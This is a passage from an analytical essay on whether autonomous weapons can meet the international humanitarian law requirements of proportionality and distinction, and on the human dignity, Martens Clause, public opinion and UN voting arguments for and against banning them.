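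They suggest that people could make this judgment beforehand and give the machine a limit on civilian deaths. During intense fighting, they say, valuing an enemy tank at one civilian "would generally be reasonable". The machine could raise the limit for a group of tanks, which is more dangerous than a single one, and adjust it depending on whether a tank was heading towards the front or away from it. If the fighting was too light for a tank to justify any civilian deaths, the commander would not use a machine with a fixed limit of one.

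Suppose a commander launches a machine with the limit set at one civilian death per tank. It finds a tank parked beside a farmhouse and estimates that a strike would kill two civilians, counting anyone it cannot identify as a civilian, as Schmitt says it must. This exceeds the limit, so the machine holds fire or consults an operator. An hour later it finds the same tank in a column of ten, passing another farmhouse on the way to the front. Its programmers have allowed three civilian deaths per tank in this situation (the figure is invented, since Schmitt and Thurnher give none). It again estimates two deaths, so it fires. If the strike kills six people because a family was hiding in a cellar, the attack may still have been lawful. Lawfulness depends on the harm that the attacker reasonably expected, as in Schmitt's case of five expected deaths and fifteen actual ones.

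The critics think the number cannot settle whether an attack is proportionate. Human Rights Watch says that proportionality takes more than balancing quantitative data and that nobody could program a robot to duplicate the psychological processes involved. Asaro adds that the values being balanced are not fixed, because people partly set them when they judge proportionality. In the example, the limit of three rests on the assumption that a column heading for the front is a threat. The column might be on its way to surrender, or towards a bridge destroyed that morning, and an officer might know this when the machine does not.

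Sharkey also wants attackers to consider whether a strike will turn the local population against the army. That is a sensible military concern, but the legal test counts only "concrete and direct" military advantage, so the concern probably carries less legal weight than he suggests.

A limit on expected civilian deaths for each tank also doesn't settle whether the total is excessive. If the machine destroys all ten tanks, with two civilian deaths expected each time, the expected total is twenty, even though no single attack exceeds the limit. Whether twenty is excessive depends on the value of the whole column, and someone must have considered that before launch.

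Schmitt answers that the law requires these judgments to be reasonable, not perfect, and that soldiers also make them quickly and roughly. This is a good answer when the limit on civilian harm is very low. If the limit were zero, the machine would only need to detect civilians and would not have to weigh harm to them against military advantage. But the army would then have to let many important targets go. The higher it sets the limit, the more it depends on an assessment of military advantage that Schmitt and Thurnher agree machines could not soon make on their own.

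### Would a ban cost civilian lives?

Schmitt argues that a ban could increase civilian deaths. If an autonomous weapon would kill two civilians and a piloted aircraft would kill five, the duty to take precautions requires a commander to use the autonomous weapon, provided it is available and would work as well. If a treaty has banned the weapon, the commander may lawfully use the aircraft, which would kill three more civilians, as long as five deaths would not be excessive.

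Schmitt and Thurnher give three reasons why the autonomous weapon might do less harm. It might carry non-lethal weapons that available crewed systems lack, it might have better sensors, or it might make better decisions in a very dangerous or fast-changing place. Only the third is a reason to let the machine decide, since an army could put the same weapons and sensors on a remotely controlled vehicle.

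They also cite Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, who said in 2011 that a robot might "be programmed to behave more ethically and far more cautiously" than a human. In the passage Asaro quotes, Kellenberger immediately asked what would happen if such reliable programming proved technically impossible.

Asaro replies to such arguments that the better machine could advise a human, who would still make the decision. Many human errors in war come from fear and exhaustion, and he points out that remote control already takes operators out of danger without automating the decision to kill.

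This works when there is time to consult a person and a communications link to reach them. A drone that has watched a house for six hours can wait another minute for an answer. But Schmitt and Thurnher expected enemies to jam communications and combat to become too fast for human operators. Under those conditions an adviser is little use, and Asaro would have to accept that his rule might sometimes result in civilian deaths. He comes close to accepting this when he says that even a process measurably better than human performance should be subject to human review.

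### How much control an adviser leaves

Advice also works only if the human does more than agree with it. In papers from 2014 onwards, Sharkey ranked weapons by how much of the decision a person makes:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve the attack.
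4. A program selects the target and a human has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey considers the first level ideal and the second acceptable if the operator deliberates. He rejects the third, although a human approves every strike, because automation bias leads operators to stop looking for evidence against the computer's recommendation. In an experiment he cites, the engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, tested people on software for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, people tasked with approving it became significantly less accurate. He considers the fourth level worse because an operator who does nothing has in effect consented.

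During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified each aircraft as an incoming missile, and the operators did not correct it. This was the opposite of the error on the *Vincennes*, where the crew disregarded a correct reading. Human supervision failed both times, but Schmitt's example suggests giving more weight to the instruments, while Sharkey's research suggests giving operators the time and information to question them.

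The better the machine becomes, the less often an operator will find a mistake, and the harder it will be to stay alert for the next one. This is a problem for Asaro's proposal as well as for Schmitt. A system that picks one target for the operator to approve belongs at Sharkey's third level. To satisfy Sharkey, it would have to present evidence and alternatives and leave the choice to the operator, which would sacrifice some of the speed that makes automation attractive.

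### The evidence since 2013

Sharkey's account of what machines can perceive is now out of date. He expected even narrow visual discrimination to take up to fifty years, and in 2011 he doubted that artificial intelligence would achieve human-like abilities within fifteen years. By 2026 general-purpose AI models could describe what the people in a photograph were doing and give sensible reasons for thinking one of them was frightened. These models learn from examples, so nobody had to define fear for them. His argument that "civilian" has no definition a programmer can use is therefore much weaker as a claim about what is possible.

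Part of the problem remains, however, because somebody has to label the people in the training images as civilians or fighters. Where fighters wear no uniform, the right label may depend on facts that no image contains. Good performance on clear photographs also does not show how well a system will perform with a cheap drone camera in smoke, against people trying to deceive it.

Autonomy has made drones more accurate in the war in Ukraine. By 2025 both sides were using drones that could stay locked on a target chosen by a pilot and steer themselves for the last part of the flight if jamming cut the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. These figures measure hits on targets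 that a human had already picked. Comparing machines with soldiers on distinction would require data on how often each attacks the wrong person in similar conditions, and armed forces have published very little of it.

In the best-known recent case of software choosing human targets, the software advised humans. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they knew Lavender was wrong about one time in ten, and that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

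If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender was at Sharkey's third level, and human approval was about as weak a check as he had predicted. The officers also said that early in the war the army had a preset limit of fifteen or twenty civilian deaths for each junior militant. Schmitt and Thurnher had suggested a limit of one civilian death for a tank.

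## Moral principle and public opinion: human dignity and the Martens Clause

Docherty's argument from human dignity would apply even to a machine that never attacked the wrong person. She developed it in *Shaking the Foundations*, a 2014 report by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, and again in Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Every human being has an inherent worth that nobody may disregard.
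2. Whether a killing respects that worth depends partly on how the killer decides. The killer must understand the value of a life and what its loss means.
3. A machine is not alive and can understand neither.
4. So a machine that decides to kill violates its victim's dignity, even if a soldier could lawfully have shot the same person.

Docherty also objects to the way these weapons represent people. An autonomous weapon finds a human target by matching sensor readings, such as heat, weight or sound, to a stored profile. Its developers have therefore reduced victims to data points long before the attack, and nobody considers them as individuals when it happens. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said such targets become "zeros and ones".

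The objection to treating people as data doesn't depend on the claim that machines cannot understand death. An intelligence officer who approves a name from Lavender's list after 20 seconds understands death, but he too has treated a person as an entry in a database.

### Asaro on arbitrary killing

Asaro argues that killing without human reason and compassion is arbitrary. In *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee*, Asaro (2025) told diplomats that any life lost by an algorithm's decision is "by definition, taken arbitrarily". Docherty thinks the machine fails to respect the victim, whereas Asaro mainly objects that no moral agent has justified the death. A sniper who regards the enemy as vermin shows the disrespect that Docherty condemns, but he may still have good reasons for each shot.

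Asaro's definition of arbitrary killing differs from the legal one. Human rights law forbids arbitrary killing, but Human Rights Watch accepts that in war this means killing that violates IHL. A machine that hits a lawful target without excessive civilian harm has not killed arbitrarily in that sense. The UN Human Rights Committee came somewhat closer to Asaro when it wrote that autonomous weapons without human compassion and judgment raise difficult questions about the right to life. It told states not to develop or use these weapons unless they had established that their use would respect that right, but it did not decide whether this was possible.

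The 2025 statement also shows that Asaro's position had narrowed. Speaking for the robot arms control committee, he accepted that regulated weapons might select military vehicles and installations for themselves under human supervision. He still opposed weapons that target people. He said that soldiers who attack a tank aim to remove a threat and accept that the crew may die, whereas a machine built to hunt infantry is meant to kill people.

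This brings Asaro much closer to Schmitt's desert example than he was in 2012. It also creates a problem for the dignity argument, because a machine understands the lives of a tank crew no better than those of infantry. If it may attack the tank, its lack of understanding cannot fully explain the wrong, which must lie in making people the target.

### Other weapons and the meaning of dignity

Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist, opposes autonomous weapons, and Docherty's reports cite her on why robots cannot empathise. But in her 2018 paper *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, she concluded that other weapons and technologies offend dignity too. For this reason, and because "dignity" has several meanings, she advised campaigners not to rely on it alone.

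Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, went further in a 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog. She asked what campaigners mean by dignity and considered two answers. One follows Immanuel Kant, who thought people have worth beyond price because they can govern themselves by moral principles. Campaigners often borrow his language when they say that machines treat people as objects. Pop replied that any weapon that kills people destroys their ability to choose, so Kant's idea of dignity cannot explain what is special about autonomous weapons.

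The other answer treats dignity as a high rank that all human beings share, an idea Pop takes from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Being killed by something of lower rank might then be degrading. But Pop points out that death from a bacterium would then also violate dignity, and she thinks it better to drop the word until people agree on what it means.

The bacterium is not a very good counterexample. A prisoner whom a government throws to a bear suffers an indignity that a hiker killed by a bear does not, even though the bear understands equally little in both cases. The difference is the government's conduct. Campaigners could make the same argument about a state that sends machines to kill.

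The comparison with other weapons is harder to answer. A gunner who shells a map square knows nothing about the individuals in it. If dignity requires somebody to consider each victim, much ordinary artillery fire violates it. If it is enough to know in general that people will die, the commander who launches an autonomous weapon knows that too. Docherty can consistently condemn anti-personnel mines, which Human Rights Watch helped to ban, but she does not propose to ban artillery.

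Vagueness alone need not disqualify a legal standard, since "excessive" is vague too. But IHL already has a specific rule on dignity. The Geneva Conventions ban "outrages upon personal dignity" against people who are in enemy hands or can no longer fight. Extending that rule to combatants under attack would be a considerable change.

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher and another founder of the robot arms control committee, offers what is probably the best version of the moral argument. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he concedes that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit. But he argues that even enemies in war owe each other a basic respect as persons, and that sending a robot to kill someone expresses contempt. He admits that this rests partly on convention, just as mutilating a corpse is disrespectful because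 of what people take the act to mean. He considers the argument's theoretical foundations weaker than some critics have claimed, but strong enough to support a prohibition.

If such killing is wrong because of what it means to people, it could become less wrong as they get used to the weapons. Public attitudes therefore matter more to Sparrow's argument than to Docherty's or Asaro's.

### Compassion and cruelty

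Schmitt called Human Rights Watch's reliance on compassion as a safeguard "empirically suspect" because emotion has also led to atrocities. In later reports, Docherty concedes that machines have advantages because they don't feel anger or fear, but cites a retired US Army Ranger who found that humans intensely resist killing.

The Ranger, Dave Grossman, relied heavily on the army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen fired their weapons in the Second World War. Later historians found little evidence that Marshall had collected the data to support this. Grossman also argued that modern training overcomes most of soldiers' resistance to killing, which weakens the case for relying on that resistance to protect civilians.

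In the dignity argument, a lack of compassion is wrong in itself. Schmitt's examples of massacres don't answer that claim, since a machine might prevent a massacre and still have no regard for the people it killed. But IHL has never regulated soldiers' feelings. A gunner who hates the enemy complies with the law if he attacks only lawful targets and takes the required precautions, and Human Rights Watch accepts that the right to life does not specifically require compassion.

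### What the Martens Clause says

The campaigners use the Martens Clause to connect these moral objections to the law. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to end a dispute about military occupation. The great powers wanted a treaty that set out the rights and duties of occupying armies, but smaller states thought the proposed rules protected their people too little. Under Martens's compromise, general principles of international law would still protect anyone the treaty did not cover until states had issued "a more complete code".

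Under the version of the Martens Clause in Additional Protocol I, principles of international law still apply to civilians and combatants "in cases not covered by this Protocol or by other international agreements". These principles come from "established custom", "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

Schmitt concentrates on the opening condition. He calls the clause a failsafe for gaps in the law and denies that lawyers must consider it in every case. Since 1899 states have made treaties on mines, incendiary weapons and cluster munitions, and general rules on targeting now cover every weapon. He concludes that there is only an "exceptionally low" chance that a future weapon would satisfy all these rules and still be unlawful under the clause.

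Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018), with Docherty as lead writer, replied that existing law covers autonomous weapons only in general terms. Nobody drafting the Geneva Conventions could have foreseen a machine that decides for itself when to use force, so the report treats the lack of specific rules as a gap. It also cites the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, which says the Martens Clause prevents people from assuming that whatever treaties do not forbid is allowed.

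The dispute is therefore about what "covered" means. Schmitt's reading fits the wording better, because the protocol's rules on distinction and proportionality apply to autonomous weapons. But the drafters in 1977 dropped the phrase about a more complete code and put the clause in the protocol's first article, so they evidently did not expect detailed treaties to make the clause obsolete.

*Heed the Call* describes three views of the clause's legal force. On the narrow view, it is only a reminder to states that customary law still applies where treaties don't cover an issue. On the broad view, humanity and public conscience are independent standards that can make a weapon unlawful. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, arguing that humanity and public conscience should guide the interpretation of unclear rules. If it is unclear, for example, whether "an attack" means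 a whole mission or each strike, his view could help the campaigners because it would favour the reading that protects people better.

Asaro's *Jus nascendi, robotic weapons and the Martens Clause* (2016) is mainly about making new law. The Latin phrase means roughly "law being born". Asaro thinks the clause invites moral reflection on which new rules humanity and public conscience call for. Schmitt could accept this without conceding that the clause already prohibits anything.

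### The Nuclear Weapons opinion

The International Court of Justice considered the clause in 1996, after the UN General Assembly asked it whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. States disagreed before the court about what the clause did. As Rupert Ticehurst explained in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (1997), Russia argued that later treaties had made it redundant. Britain accepted that the lack of a treaty ban did not make nuclear weapons lawful, but said one still had to find a prohibition in customary law. Nauru argued that the clause had much more force of its own.

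The court rejected Russia's position, saying that the clause's continuing existence and applicability were "not to be doubted". It also called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, and Human Rights Watch quotes this remark in support of a ban on autonomous weapons. But the court used the clause only to confirm that the existing principles of humanitarian law apply to nuclear weapons. By eleven votes to three, it found no comprehensive and universal prohibition of those weapons in either treaty or customary law. It said that using them would generally violate humanitarian law, but it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

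The opinion does not entirely support Schmitt, because the court invoked the clause alongside rules it thought already applied, not just to fill a gap. But it favours him on the practical question, since the court did not use public conscience to ban nuclear weapons, which had horrified people for fifty years. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen gave the clause a stronger role, but in a dissent. In the *Hofstra Law Review* in 2012, Tyler Evans called the clause a "tenuous but discernible threat" to autonomous weapons, and he was probably right to call it tenuous.

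The campaigners have better evidence that the clause can influence lawmaking. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them in war. ICRC lawyers had appealed to the clause, and the European Parliament used its wording when it urged states to ratify the ban. Schmitt calls this the only modern case of states banning a weapon before anyone fielded it, and says they gave up little because lasers that blind temporarily can usually do the same job. Even so, states needed a treaty to ban the lasers. The United States took a similar view in 2015, denying that the clause prohibits any particular weapon but accepting that it was relevant to discussing the moral issues.

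### Surveys and expert opinion

To show what public conscience requires, Human Rights Watch cites four surveys by the American political scientist Charli Carpenter, the Open Roboethics group, the polling company Ipsos and pollsters in Belgium.

| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | About 1,000 Americans | 55% opposed the trend towards using the weapons |
| Open Roboethics, 2015 | Over 1,000 people from 54 countries | 56% opposed developing and using them |
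| Ipsos, 2017 | 11,500 people in 25 countries | 56% opposed using them |
| Belgian poll, 2018 | About 1,000 Belgians | 60% wanted Belgium to support efforts to ban them; 23% disagreed |

Ipsos polls for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots later found slightly more opposition, 61 per cent in 2018 and 62 per cent in 2020. The majorities are consistent but not very large, and respondents' reasons vary. In the Open Roboethics survey, only 34 per cent of all respondents opposed the weapons mainly because humans should always make life-and-death decisions. Others worried about reliability, proliferation or accountability. Human Rights Watch notes that 73 per cent of active-duty personnel in Carpenter's survey were opposed, but a national sample of that size can have included only a few of them.

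Wording and context change people's answers. For *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz gave Americans different scenarios. They became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violated public conscience. None of the questions in the table mentioned such benefits or threats.

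Human Rights Watch admits that polls alone are not enough, and Asaro defines conscience as a felt moral duty, which is more demanding than an opinion. In a 2017 post on the ICRC's blog, Sparrow added that the relevant public is the whole world, that most people know little about these weapons and that their views can change quickly. He proposed relying instead on the conclusions of open and inclusive debate, in which people have to give reasons. This standard is more sensible, but it doesn't include a way to tell when the debate has reached a conclusion.

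Human Rights Watch gives more weight to experts who have studied the subject. More than 20 Nobel Peace Prize laureates called autonomous weapons "unconscionable" in 2014, and over 160 religious leaders called them an affront to human dignity. By 2018 more than 3,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed the 2015 open letter, but it was mainly about the danger of an arms race. Such letters also record only those who agree. Sparrow worries about the opposite bias in expert majorities, because specialists on new weapons often live in the states developing them and work closely with the armed forces.

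### UN votes and Schmitt's prediction

Votes at the United Nations show what governments want, but not always their reasons. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. In it, the Assembly expressed concern and asked the secretary-general to collect states' views. A second resolution passed a year later by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and set up the consultations at which Asaro spoke in 2025. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the 2023 resolution, joined Russia in voting against it.

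These majorities are much larger than those in the opinion polls, but the resolutions called for talks and did not declare the weapons illegal. The 1996 opinion suggests that even a declaration might not have been enough to establish a customary ban. The Assembly had repeatedly called the use of nuclear weapons unlawful, but the court found that too many states had voted against those resolutions or abstained.

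In February 2013 Schmitt predicted that the call for a ban was "unlikely to find traction". He thought it unlikely that any state would seriously consider one until governments better understood the weapons' military potential and humanitarian risks. He was wrong about individual states, as Pakistan called for a ban at the UN Human Rights Council that May, and 26 states supported one by April 2018.

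The demand also changed as it gained support. In 2021 the ICRC called for new rules, including bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, according to *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* by the British campaign group Article 36. Human Rights Watch now asks for similar bans, with regulation of the remaining systems, and counted at least 129 states in favour of a binding treaty by 2025. This is still far more than Schmitt expected, but less than the ban on all fully autonomous weapons that he was criticising.

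In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States and Russia have opposed a binding instrument.

Schmitt argued that states accept limits on weapons only after weighing humanitarian concerns against their military interests, and this explanation has held up better than his forecast. States lost little military advantage by giving up blinding lasers, but autonomous weapons may become central to how the major powers fight. The Geneva forum works by consensus, so any one of those powers can block a treaty there. Human Rights Watch therefore wants negotiations in a forum that can decide by vote, but the resulting treaty would bind only the states that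 joined it.
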